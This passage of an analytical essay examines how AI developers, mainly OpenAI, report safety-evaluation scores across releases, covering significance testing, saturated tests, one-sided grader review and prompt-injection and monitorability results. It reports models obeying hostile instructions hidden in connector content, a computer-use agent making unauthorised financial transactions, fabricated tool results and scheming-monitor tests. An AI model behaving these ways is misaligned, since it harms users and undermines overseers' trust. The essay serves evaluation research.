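| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2: content, images, mental health and prompt injection | 8 | 10 | 0.81 |

The first row can be defended because its tests all measure whether a model produces unsafe content or follows hostile instructions. The data-destruction tests, on which GPT-5.5 improved, measure whether an agent preserves a user's work, and the health scores partly measure the quality of medical answers. But nobody fixed that grouping in advance, so someone who had seen the results could choose the first row to get a significant decline or add the health scores to dismiss it. The 0.013 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the grouping had been chosen beforehand.

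The scores are also related to one another. A model that becomes slightly more willing to answer borderline requests may do worse on several tests at once, so the 17 scores may provide much less evidence than 17 independent ones would. The sign test treats them as independent, so its p-value is too small. Greater willingness to answer would still be a real change in the model, but a grader that misread GPT-5.5's writing style could lower many scores without any change in safety. The number of scores that fell doesn't show which of these happened.

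Scores also cannot go above 1.000, which GPT-5.4 reached on nonviolent illicit behaviour and extremism, so GPT-5.5 could only match it or do worse on those two tests. Removing them raises the p-value but leaves it below 0.05. The last row of the table is a check on whether the tests were built in a way that made every new model look worse. If they were, GPT-5.4 should have shown the same pattern, but slightly more of its scores rose than fell.

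The evidence suggests a modest decline on these tests. The 17 scores fell by 1.6 points on average, and the median change was a fall of 0.8 points. "On par" fairly describes changes of this size if readers take it to mean "not very different". But the individual significance tests don't justify the phrase by themselves, because they ignore the pattern of losses across the scores.

Losses can also add up across releases. On the test that OpenAI renamed from violence to gore, the July card gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.877, GPT-5.4 0.831, GPT-5.5 0.800 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.708. The smallest set that fits these scores has 65 prompts, of which the four models would have passed 57, 54, 52 and 46. None of the three declines between consecutive models is statistically significant, but the total decline from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol is, with a p-value of about 0.03.

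This example relies on hindsight, since it starts from the highest score in the row. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.800, and the fall from that score to GPT-5.6 Sol's would not be significant. But the example shows how every card in a series could truthfully report no significant loss while the model family became clearly worse.

OpenAI did report this decline, writing that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones "with the exception of gore". For Sol, the flagship, the loss compared with GPT-5.5 would not have been significant with 65 prompts, so OpenAI could have dismissed it with its usual phrase. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, lost 20 and 21.5 points, enough to be significant even with so few prompts. OpenAI judged the three models together and acknowledged a loss that it might have missed if it had looked at Sol alone.

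### The cost of crediting gains and ignoring losses

Treating gains and losses differently can make noise look like progress. Suppose each new model is exactly as safe as the last, so that the measured difference, X, is due only to chance. Let X be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. A reader who accepts every gain and treats every loss as no change records X when it is positive and zero otherwise.

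Half of the releases will show a gain, and the average size of those gains is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The other half count as zero. The average recorded change per release is therefore:

s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

If s is 2 points, the reader records an average gain of 0.8 points per release, or 8 points over ten releases, although nothing has improved. For example, ten measured changes might be +3, −2, +1, −3, +2, −1, +1, −2, +1 and 0. These add up to zero, but the gains alone add up to 8.

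The false gain is larger on smaller tests. If two models each answer 500 prompts and both have a true pass rate of 95%, s is about 1.4 points and the false gain averages 0.6 points per release. If they each answer 65 prompts and have a true pass rate of 83%, s is about 6.6 points and the false gain averages about 2.6 points.

Requiring gains to be significant removes most of the bias. If the reader credits only gains that pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and still sets every loss to zero, the average false gain per release falls to about 0.06s. If s is 2 points, the false gain over ten releases is about 1.2 points instead of 8. To remove the rest, the reader would have to apply the same threshold to losses.

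Worse, a reader who ignores losses can't notice a real decline. Suppose each release truly makes the model 2 points worse, and s is again 2 points. After ten releases the model has lost 20 points, but a reader who counts only the apparent gains produced by chance will, on average, have recorded a total improvement of about 1.7 points.

OpenAI's content tables don't fit this model exactly, because OpenAI called GPT-5.5 "on par" and claimed no credit for its three gains. Its descriptions of other tests come closer. In March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 "outperforms previous models" on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where its scores had risen by 1.0, 3.2 and 2.2 points. In April, all three scores fell, by 0.4, 0.4 and 4.0 points. OpenAI reported them without saying whether performance had worsened, below an introduction stating that such tests had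 "enabled continued improvements in safety performance". The March card had used the same phrase, so OpenAI may have failed to update it.

OpenAI also described gains and losses differently on a test of how often a coding agent avoids accidentally destroying a user's work. When GPT-5.4 scored 0.86, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the two models "approximately on par". When GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, OpenAI wrote that it "performs better than earlier versions". In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and a new run of GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, and OpenAI wrote that Sol "remains strong" and is "slightly below" its predecessor.

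OpenAI thus called a four-point gain "better" and a five-point loss "slightly below". As context for the loss, it noted that it had stopped adding cautious instructions to the prompt and that Sol matched GPT-5.5 on a combined measure of finishing the task and avoiding damage. But a reader who counted the gain and overlooked the two losses would think the models had improved by four points since GPT-5.3-Codex, when the printed scores had fallen from 0.88 to 0.83.

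Readers of OpenAI's cards can detect this kind of error because the tables usually give the scores, often for several generations. In the April table, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.1 in seven of nine content categories, so the decline from GPT-5.4 followed a longer period of improvement. Google's cards give only the changes, so if readers believe some kinds of change more readily than others, the resulting error will accumulate from one release to the next.

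### A two-sided test in the GPT-5.6 card

The GPT-5.6 card also contains a better use of significance testing. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used an automated grader to look for disallowed content. It did the same with GPT-5.5, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both models. It then compared the two models' violation rates using a two-sided Fisher test with a significance threshold of 0.1, which treats rises and falls alike.

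That threshold is less strict than the usual 0.05, which makes real losses easier to detect but produces more false alarms. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not corrected for testing many categories. If it tested eleven, the number it had listed for GPT-5.4, about one significant result would be expected by chance. Two categories showed statistically significant changes. Violations involving sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% of responses to 0.07%, and mental-health violations fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

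The samples must have been far larger than 53, because a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would reach the 0.1 threshold only if each model had answered roughly 80,000 prompts. Ordinary conversations also represent normal use better than prompts chosen for their difficulty. A non-significant result from this forecast can therefore rule out large increases in categories where violations aren't too rare, which the small content tests can't do.

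OpenAI used the same test for both changes but interpreted only the loss. It called the relative increase in sexual content "notable", then wrote that the absolute rate was low, that the model met its safety bar and that the result did not "materially change" the overall risk. Those are reasonable grounds for releasing a model. The mental-health gain was smaller, at about one response in 10,000 compared with two in 10,000 for the loss, so the same reasoning applies to it even more strongly, but OpenAI did not call it immaterial.

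The difference could have an innocent explanation, since staff deciding whether to release a model have to ask whether a loss is acceptable but don't have to ask that about a gain. OpenAI also didn't use the mental-health result to claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer. It forecast that, overall, the two models would produce "about the same amount" of disallowed content, which doesn't give either change more weight because of its direction.

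## Can a saturated test still reveal a decline?

Scores on a saturated test bunch near the top, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. A model that already passes almost every prompt has little room to score higher, so the test may not show further progress. But the model's score can still fall across nearly the whole scale, so a ceiling effect is a poor reason to ignore a decline.

### Why losses stand out near the top

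On a 500-prompt test, a 90% pass rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. At 99.8%, the standard error is only about 0.2 points, so a loss of the same size is much easier to distinguish from chance. The table compares the two starting points using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, assuming the new model also answers 500 prompts.

| | Old model passes 90% | Old model passes 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
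| Standard error of the old score | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Largest possible gain | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Smallest significant gain | about 4 points | none |
| Smallest significant loss | about 4 points | 1.4 points |

A model at 99.8% has failed one prompt. Its successor can improve only by passing that prompt, which could easily be luck. Even a perfect successor would show a statistically significant gain only if the old model had failed at least six prompts. But a successor that fails eight prompts would show a statistically significant decline. If the ceiling justifies treating gains and losses differently, it justifies taking losses more seriously.

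A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty, although the standard formula gives it a standard error of zero. A model that passes all 500 prompts in a test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is three divided by the number of prompts.

Percentage points are a poor measure of change near the ceiling. A fall from 99.8% to 96.3% and a fall from 50% to 46.5% are both losses of 3.5 points, but the failure rate rises more than eighteenfold in the first case, from 0.2% to 3.7%, and by only 7% in the second. The odds of passing, meaning the number of passes for each failure, drop from 499 to 26 in the first case and from 1 to 0.87 in the second. Ratios can mislead too, because going from one failure to two is a doubling. A report should therefore print the number of failures beside any ratio.

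Developers already report small gains near the top of a scale as improvements. In a research post about training a model to put higher-priority instructions first, OpenAI listed rises from 0.96 to 0.99 and from 0.97 to 0.99 in its table of robustness results. These gains are worth listing because failures fell by about three-quarters and two-thirds. Under the heading "No capability regressions", the same post shows that the rate at which the model's chat answers beat an older model's fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and that a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A reader who skims the headings would miss these losses, which are larger than the gains in absolute terms, though OpenAI could argue that people's preferences aren't a capability.

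### The prompt-injection scores

Connectors link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. OpenAI's connectors test hides hostile instructions in the material a connector returns and measures how often the model resists them. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave scores of 0.649 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2, 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. It did not comment on the fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which returned the score to roughly GPT-5.2's level.

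Sample size is less of a problem here than it was for extremism. A score of 0.998 requires at least about 400 prompts, because a single failure on a smaller set would lower the score further. If every model answered the same prompts once, the smallest set that fits all four scores has 407 prompts. On that set, GPT-5.4 would have failed one prompt and GPT-5.5 would have failed 15. The p-value for that difference is about 0.0005, and it would be lower on a larger set.

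The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats the prompts as independent. Many may share a template, so a model vulnerable to one trick would fail a whole group at once. If the true standard error were three times the simple one, as Miller found on a reading test, the fall would no longer be statistically significant. The fall would still have been worth mentioning, since a trick that works across a whole group of prompts is useful to an attacker.

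In September, OpenAI reported results from a newer test built around GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent attacks. On attacks hidden in outside content, it reported that the models' success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, and called this "a substantial improvement". The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a change almost the same size as the rise from 0.2% to 3.7% in April, which OpenAI had not commented on.

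This is an unusually close match for a sign-reversal check, but the tests were different. Astra's gain also had outside support. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. GPT-5.5's fall had no such confirmation in April, which would justify describing it cautiously but doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out of the text.

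The loss had disappeared by July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on the connectors test instead of 0.963. The only explanation was a general note that scores for earlier models "may vary slightly". OpenAI may have updated GPT-5.5 after its release, repaired the test or corrected a mistake in the April run. The scores for the three older models stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI reused them without testing those models again.

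The revision doesn't look like an effort to make GPT-5.5 appear safer, because OpenAI also lowered several of the model's scores in July, including one for simulated mental-health conversations that fell from 0.981 to 0.820. But the April card showed a large loss without explaining it, and the loss was absent from the July card.

The July card also introduced a harder version of the test, with stronger attacks aimed at search and function calling (the model's use of outside software). The table lists these scores beside the connectors scores and the results for indirect GPT-Red attacks. OpenAI added a GPT-Red comparison to the web version of the card in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures for all three GPT-5.6 models. A dash means these sources give no score.

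| Model | Connectors, April | Connectors, July | Search and function calling | Indirect GPT-Red attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.423 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.568 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.697 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.999 | 0.897 | 0.971 |
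| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 0.998 |

GPT-5.5 has no score on the search and function calling test, which would have been a good check on whether the model had really become easier to manipulate. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.697 on that test, so there was plenty of room for the score to rise or fall.

### When the last failures are mistakes in the test

The best argument for ignoring small losses near the ceiling is that the remaining failures may be errors in the test. Some prompts are ambiguous, and some grading rules reject good answers. Once models pass all the sound items, only the faulty ones can change the score.

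Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from January 2026, shows how large such errors can be. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were unclear and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed the errors and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Grading errors can't account for the whole difference, because the set-up changed too.

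Models can even score higher for worse behaviour when prompts are faulty. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR in which agents were asked to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. On a test with many such tasks, the better model could get the lower score.

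A noise ceiling is the level above which differences in scores mostly reflect errors in the test, such as graders rejecting correct answers. If graders do this on 2% of prompts, a flawless model will score about 98%. The ceiling can be far below 100%. In July, OpenAI wrote that HealthBench, its test of medical answers, was "approaching a noise ceiling", although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 57.0 out of 100.

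Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench score fell from 57.7 to 57.0, while the score on the more specialised HealthBench Professional rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. It recommended the professional version for measuring further progress, but continued to publish results from both.

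OpenAI applied the idea fairly evenly in July, when it described both a 0.4-point rise on HealthBench and a 0.1-point fall on one of its variants as "flat". In September, it repeated the warning about the noise ceiling but called Astra's 1.3-point rise on HealthBench "a smaller increase". The rise may be real, since a test approaching its noise ceiling can still show some progress. But a developer that cites a noise ceiling to discount a loss should be equally doubtful of a gain of the same size.

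GPT-5.4's score on the connectors test limits how much of the difference between the models faulty prompts could explain. If a prompt were impossible to pass, GPT-5.4 would have failed it too, and it failed only 0.2% of the prompts. Random grading errors that affect both models equally don't explain the difference either, because they would rarely produce one failure for one model and 15 for the other. Unless something went wrong with the April run, any grading errors behind the difference would have to affect GPT-5.5 in particular. For example, GPT-5.5 might quote a hostile instruction to warn the user, and the grader might count the quotation as obedience.

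Reading the failures would settle whether the decline is real, and there are few to read when scores are near the ceiling. On 407 prompts, GPT-5.5 would have failed 15 times and GPT-5.4 once. Reviewers could judge whether each of these answers obeyed the hostile instruction, without knowing which model wrote it. If GPT-5.4's failure was real, the loss would remain statistically significant if only two or three of GPT-5.5's failures were false positives, but not if eight were. Rerunning the failed prompts several times on both models would show whether GPT-5.5 fails them consistently or failed by chance.

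Anthropic recommends this kind of reading for every evaluation. As a rule, it does not take scores "at face value" until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts. The rule has no exception for good results, which matters for a saturated test because a grader that misses violations could also produce a score of 99.8%.

### Keeping an easy test as an alarm

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work. They expect these tests to pass nearly every time, so a failure attracts attention. Engineers wouldn't normally delete such a test just because the program had passed it for a year.

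Anthropic applies the same idea to AI agents. It distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression evaluations, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Once models master a capability evaluation, it can "graduate" into the regression suite, the set of tests that developers run repeatedly to catch declines. A test at 100% cannot show improvement, but a fall in its score means that "something is broken and needs to be improved".

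By this standard, the connectors test had become a good regression test by the time GPT-5.4 scored 0.998, and the fall to 0.963 was the kind of decline such a test is meant to detect. Anthropic's training material also recommends adding a permanent test to the suite after each incident in real use, and it advises Anthropic's customers to review any change to an agent's instructions that lowers the pass rate before adopting it.

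Saturation affects capability tests and safety tests differently. Anthropic's example of saturation in the January post is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which leading models' scores had risen from 30% to more than 80% within a year. When a capability test is saturated, a large improvement in ability can look small. On a safety test, developers want the score to stay at the ceiling and need to know whether it has dropped, which a saturated test can still show.

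A small drop in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores shows why such drops are worth investigating. OpenAI tests whether a computer-use agent asks for confirmation before making a financial transaction. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98, and OpenAI did not comment on the difference. In September, it published a harder set of workplace tasks with deliberately confusing instructions. Even with a policy telling it when to ask, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%. OpenAI gave no result for GPT-5.5 on those tasks, so they can't confirm a decline, but they do show that a model can score 0.98 on an easy test and still have a substantial problem.

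A failure is more worrying if the attack is old and the model has had every chance to learn to resist it. There are reasonable objections to keeping every old test, but they are reasons to doubt a high score. Attackers change their methods, so resisting last year's attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist this year's. A developer may also have trained the model on the old attacks, which makes a high score even less informative.

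In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it uses regression testing to make sure the model resists jailbreaks discovered in earlier rounds. It may also still run the old connectors prompts internally, but readers can't tell because the card no longer reports the result.

### Replacing a test without losing the record

OpenAI retired both older prompt-injection tests in September because it said recent models had saturated them. That fits the connectors test, on which all three GPT-5.6 models scored at least 0.999. But the last published scores on the other test, which covers search and function calling, ranged from 0.897 to 0.946, with GPT-5.6 Sol failing 9% of the attacks. Astra may have passed nearly all of them, but OpenAI did not publish its score.

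OpenAI has often replaced easy tests with harder ones. It introduced its current tests of disallowed content because the earlier versions had become "relatively saturated", and before releasing GPT-5.4 it replaced a jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation. Harder tests leave room to see both gains and losses. The new attacks on agents are also harder. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

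Retiring a test ends a series of comparable scores. The new test may omit the old attacks, so it could miss a later model becoming vulnerable to them again. A developer can also decide to retire a test after seeing a disappointing score, unless it has written down a rule beforehand. There is no sign that this happened with the connectors test, since its last scores were nearly perfect.

Running the old and new tests together for at least one release preserves much of the record. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, whose card had scores on both older tests from the start. In August, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red for the same models. When Astra arrived, OpenAI could therefore compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test without converting one kind of score into another.

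Conversion would not have worked well anyway. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna did worst on search and function calling but best against indirect GPT-Red attacks, according to TechRepublic's figures. The two tests evidently measure somewhat different weaknesses. The connectors test could not link them because it had almost no failures left to compare. Running the old and new tests side by side is more useful if it begins before the old test reaches its ceiling, and more useful still if evaluators also run the next model on the old test once. Astra's scores on the retired tests would have shown whether it had kept its predecessors' resistance to the old attacks.

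Scores on old tests can also shift during an overlap for reasons unrelated to the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports connectors scores of 0.990 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.5 Instant. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates, the same two models score 0.998 and 1.000. Both scores rose by 0.008, so a change in the test or its grader seems likely, but OpenAI doesn't mention one. Because the scores were already near the maximum, this small shift removed most of the recorded failures.

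The replacement tests are already close to saturation. Astra's score of 99.79% against indirect GPT-Red attacks is almost the same as GPT-5.4's on the connectors test, and the next model can improve on it by only 0.21 points. Scores are this high partly because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, so its newer models have already faced similar attacks. Gray Swan's result of 8.5% over 15 attempts suggests that other attacks still work.

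Evaluators can make a saturated test informative again by running each prompt several times, without replacing the prompts. Anthropic describes a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. If failures are spread evenly across the prompts, a model that passes 99.8% of single attempts will pass ten in a row about 98% of the time, while a model that passes 96.3% will do so about 69% of the time. A drop of 3.5 points on single attempts becomes a drop of about 29 points over ten. The drop over ten would be smaller if a few prompts caused all the failures, but evaluators would then know which prompts to read.

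## What happens when only the bad results are rechecked?

Automated graders make some mistakes that lower a model's score and others that raise it. Evaluators who reread the responses only after a disappointing score will mostly find the first kind. Each correction may be right, but together they make new models look better than they are. Three cases from OpenAI's 2026 system cards show how this can happen, although some of OpenAI's other reviews confirmed that a loss was real.

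### Translation requests and the hate score

OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's low hate score to harmless translation requests, which is plausible. A moderator or journalist might well need a hateful post translated into English, and a grader could easily count the hateful text in the translation as a violation.

OpenAI does not explain in the footnote why the fault lowered GPT-5.5's score more than GPT-5.4's, though both models presumably received the same requests. GPT-5.4 may have declined to translate, so the grader passed its responses. In that case, the models did behave differently, but the difference was harmless. Or GPT-5.4 may have translated some of the passages too, and its score of 0.943 was also too low. OpenAI could have settled this by removing the translation requests and recomputing every score in the row. Instead, it printed the original scores with an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's.

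In July, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories into a single evaluation and listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000. The older models' scores suggest that it did not rerun them:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, April | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Harassment, April | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate and harassment merged, July | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 |

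The three older models had scored 10 to 15 points lower on harassment than on hate, so adding the harassment prompts should have changed their scores. Yet their merged scores match their old hate scores to three decimal places. OpenAI apparently compared GPT-5.5's result on a revised test with the older models' results on the unrevised one. The April card shows a loss of 7.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and the July card shows a gain of 5.7, but neither comparison is reliable.

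Translation requests can't explain the whole revision. GPT-5.5 had also failed 17.8% of the harassment prompts in April, and OpenAI did not attribute those failures to translation. By July it failed none of the merged prompts, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the model. GPT-5.5's score for hate on the image test also rose, from 0.981 to 0.999, while the three older models' scores stayed the same. Correcting only the newest model's results distorts the comparison, even if no one intended to flatter GPT-5.5.

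### Fabricated facts

OpenAI was more tentative about the rise in fabricated facts, suspecting that removing personal details from the test conversations had produced false positives. Presumably, an answer that mentions a name or date missing from the edited conversation can look made up.

Grader mistakes would explain the rise only if they affected the two models differently. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes equally often on both models, the measured change will be smaller than the real one but usually in the right direction. OpenAI gave no evidence that the mistakes affected the models differently, and promised to investigate.

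The same process produced the results for the other categories. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card in *GPT 5.5*, these included large drops in how often the model fabricated tool results or presented partial answers as complete. OpenAI warned that all the estimates probably contained meaningful bias, but suggested a specific fault only for the category that had got worse.

Three months later, OpenAI reported a further but not statistically significant increase in fabricated facts for GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that the overall rate was very low and that the grader for this category was "known to have lower precision", meaning that a smaller share of its flags are correct. It did not give the grader's precision or say what the promised investigation had found.

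Low precision is common when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one response in 2,000 contains a fabricated fact, and the grader catches three-quarters of these but also flags one in 2,000 acceptable responses. More than half of its flags will be wrong. But this would be true for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so low precision alone doesn't explain why one model received more flags.

### Two reviewed losses and an unreviewed gain

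Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use a second model, called a monitor, to read it. OpenAI tests whether the monitor can infer specified facts about a model's behaviour from that reasoning. The monitor scores high only if it detects the behaviour when it is present and does not report it when it is absent.

In a revision of the GPT-5.4 card dated 24 April 2026, OpenAI reported substantial losses compared with GPT-5 Thinking on two tests, Memory and Anti-Scheming. Staff then read cases the monitor had apparently misjudged. In the Memory test, the model receives a hint, and a separate grader decides whether the hint changed the final answer. The monitor often reported, apparently correctly, that the model had used the hint in its reasoning, but if the grader found no effect on the answer, the test counted this as a false positive. In the Anti-Scheming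 test, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader checked for one specific failure.

OpenAI concluded that the Anti-Scheming loss "looks more like an evaluation limitation than a genuine monitorability drop". It thought a substantial part of the Memory loss might also come from the test, but could not rule out a real change. It dropped both tests until it could repair them.

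These faults are specific and plausible, but GPT-5 took the same tests, so OpenAI still needed to explain why the faults lowered GPT-5.4's scores more. It noted that GPT-5.4's reasoning was much shorter on these two tests, which may partly explain the difference, but it did not describe reading GPT-5's cases for comparison. It also did not describe any review of the Impossible Tasks test, on which GPT-5.4 had improved.

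The original card, which OpenAI published in March, shows why gains need checking too. Two of the results were the reverse of those in April:

| Test | March card | April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment (a group that includes Anti-Scheming) | Large gain, no review described | Large loss, reviewed and mostly discounted |
| Impossible Tasks | Loss, no manual review described | Gain, no review described |
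| Memory | Loss, reviewed and discounted | Loss, reviewed and partly discounted |
| Health queries with missing evidence | Loss, reviewed and discounted | Not among the substantial losses |

In March, OpenAI wrote that monitorability for agentic misalignment had "improved substantially" and was near 100%. Seven weeks later, it reported a substantial loss in the same group. It had since added a filtering method to make some estimates less sensitive to noise, which may have caused the reversal. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the revision, but in March it had looked for faults in two of the tests that showed losses while accepting a gain that became a loss in the new analysis.

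Dropping the tests can also bias later averages. The GPT-5.5 card reports that the model's overall monitorability is comparable to that of other GPT-5 models, but the average no longer includes Memory or Anti-Scheming. If a developer checks for faults only in tests that show losses, equally faulty tests that show gains will stay in the average.

### Reviews that confirmed a loss

OpenAI sometimes reviews a bad result and concludes that it is real. In the GPT-5.5 card, it examined two losses on monitorability tests involving health questions and judged both genuine. For one, it tried several versions of the monitor's instructions to see whether better wording would remove the loss, but this helped only a little. In September, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and accepted it as real.

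OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes a review of a loss but not of a gain on the same test. It compares the Thinking and Instant versions of the model with their predecessors on a set of jailbreaks. The Thinking version improved, and OpenAI wrote simply that it "performs better". The Instant version got worse, so OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors came from the grader, while the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help. The same grader presumably marked the Thinking version's responses, but OpenAI did not say whether it made mistakes there too.

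In March, OpenAI wrote that it used its tests on representative conversations "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions" and would investigate further if it saw more substantial deterioration. This is a sensible way to catch regressions, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the corrected results to measure progress.

The GPT-5.6 card treats gains and losses more evenly. In the monitorability section, OpenAI explained two of the gains as well as several losses. It also warned that one apparent loss was highly uncertain because each of the model's scores was based on only two to five positive cases.

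### How a one-sided review creates a gain

The size of the bias depends on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Let v be the true share of responses that violate the policy, f the share of acceptable responses that the grader wrongly flags, and m the share of violations that it misses. The share of all responses that it flags is:

v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

The first term, v(1 − m), is the violations the grader catches, and the second is the false positives. If careful reviewers read every flagged response and clear the false positives, only the first term remains. They can't find the missed violations, vm, because the grader never flagged them.

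Suppose an old and a new model both commit violations in 4% of their responses, and the grader misses 25% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses. The grader then flags 5.9% of each model's responses. If the developer reviews only the new model's flags and removes the false ones, the new model's rate falls to 3.0% while the old model's stays at 5.9%. Violations seem to have halved, although the models are equally safe.

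The same review can also hide a real decline. The last column of this table shows a new model that commits twice as many violations as the old one:

| Per 1,000 responses | Old model | New model, equally safe | New model, twice the violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Violations the grader catches | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Acceptable responses it flags | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Total flags | 59 | 59 | 88 |
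| Published count if staff review only the new model | 59 | 30 | 60 |

In the last case, the developer would see flags rise from 59 to 88, investigate, and correctly find that nearly a third of the new model's flags were false positives. The corrected count would be 60, almost the same as the old model's 59. The developer could honestly report that grader error explained the loss, even though violations had doubled.

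Reviewing only when the new model looks worse reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the two models are equally safe, the new one will look worse about half the time by chance. Removing the new model's false positives in those cases, but not the old model's, produces a false gain of at least 1.4 points per release on average.

Reviewing both models' flags is much better. In the example of doubled violations, the corrected rates would be 3.0% and 6.0%, which are both too low but still show the doubling. This works because the grader misses the same share of each model's violations. If it missed half of the new model's violations instead of a quarter, both corrected rates would be 3.0% even if the true rate had risen from 4% to 6%. Google's manual review of losses has the same limitation, since it covers only flagged content.

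### The same problem in medical testing

Doctors often check a positive screening test with a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy, but send most patients who test negative home. If researchers assess the screening test using only the patients who had the second procedure, they will overlook many of the cases it missed and overestimate its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects). Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias.

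Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction method in *Biometrics* in 1983. It requires verifying at least some of the negative results. Researchers estimate how common the disease is among verified positives and verified negatives separately, then weight each estimate by the share of all patients who had that result. The method assumes that the decision to verify a patient depended only on the test result and other recorded facts.

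In the example with 4% violations, reviewers would find that about 51% of the flagged responses were real violations. If they also read a random sample of the passed responses, they would find violations in about 1.1% of them. Weighting the two figures by the 5.9% of responses that the grader flagged and the 94.1% that it passed gives the true rate:

0.059 × 0.51 + 0.941 × 0.011 ≈ 0.04

Developers sometimes estimate how many violations their graders miss. OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severe and 63 they considered borderline. The monitor rated the first group severe 97.6% of the time and the second group 69% of the time. But verification bias may affect these figures too. OpenAI writes that its staff mainly review transcripts the monitor has already rated severe. If the 21 transcripts came from that process, they would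 exclude any violations the monitor had missed, and 97.6% would be too high.

Older evidence suggests that uncorrected errors tend to favour what researchers expect. In 1978, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal combined 21 studies of how accurately people recorded data. They recorded about 1% of observations wrongly, and about two-thirds of the errors supported their own hypothesis, compared with the half expected by chance. Selective checking is only one possible cause of this imbalance. Errors in 1% of observations would often be too few to change a conclusion, but a language model that grades thousands of responses can make many more errors.

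### Why evaluators should still investigate surprises

A large, unexpected fall in a score is a good reason to check the test for faults. Staff have limited time before a release, and a test that suddenly gives a strange result is more likely to be broken than one that gives its usual result. OpenAI's account of the translation requests may well be correct. If so, publishing 0.868 without the footnote would have misled readers, and checking a random sample of results might not have uncovered the problem as quickly.

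A developer may also review a poor result solely to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI examined the failures on an image test for self-harm, found false positives and concluded that the model met its launch requirements. That conclusion is only about the new model, so it does not depend on reviewing the old one as carefully.

An unchecked explanation deserves less weight. Mowshowitz accepted that false positives might explain GPT-5.5's rise in fabricated facts, but objected to relying on that explanation before OpenAI had investigated. He argued in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in an alignment test has "to assume the worst case". Here that would mean assuming the measured rise is entirely real.

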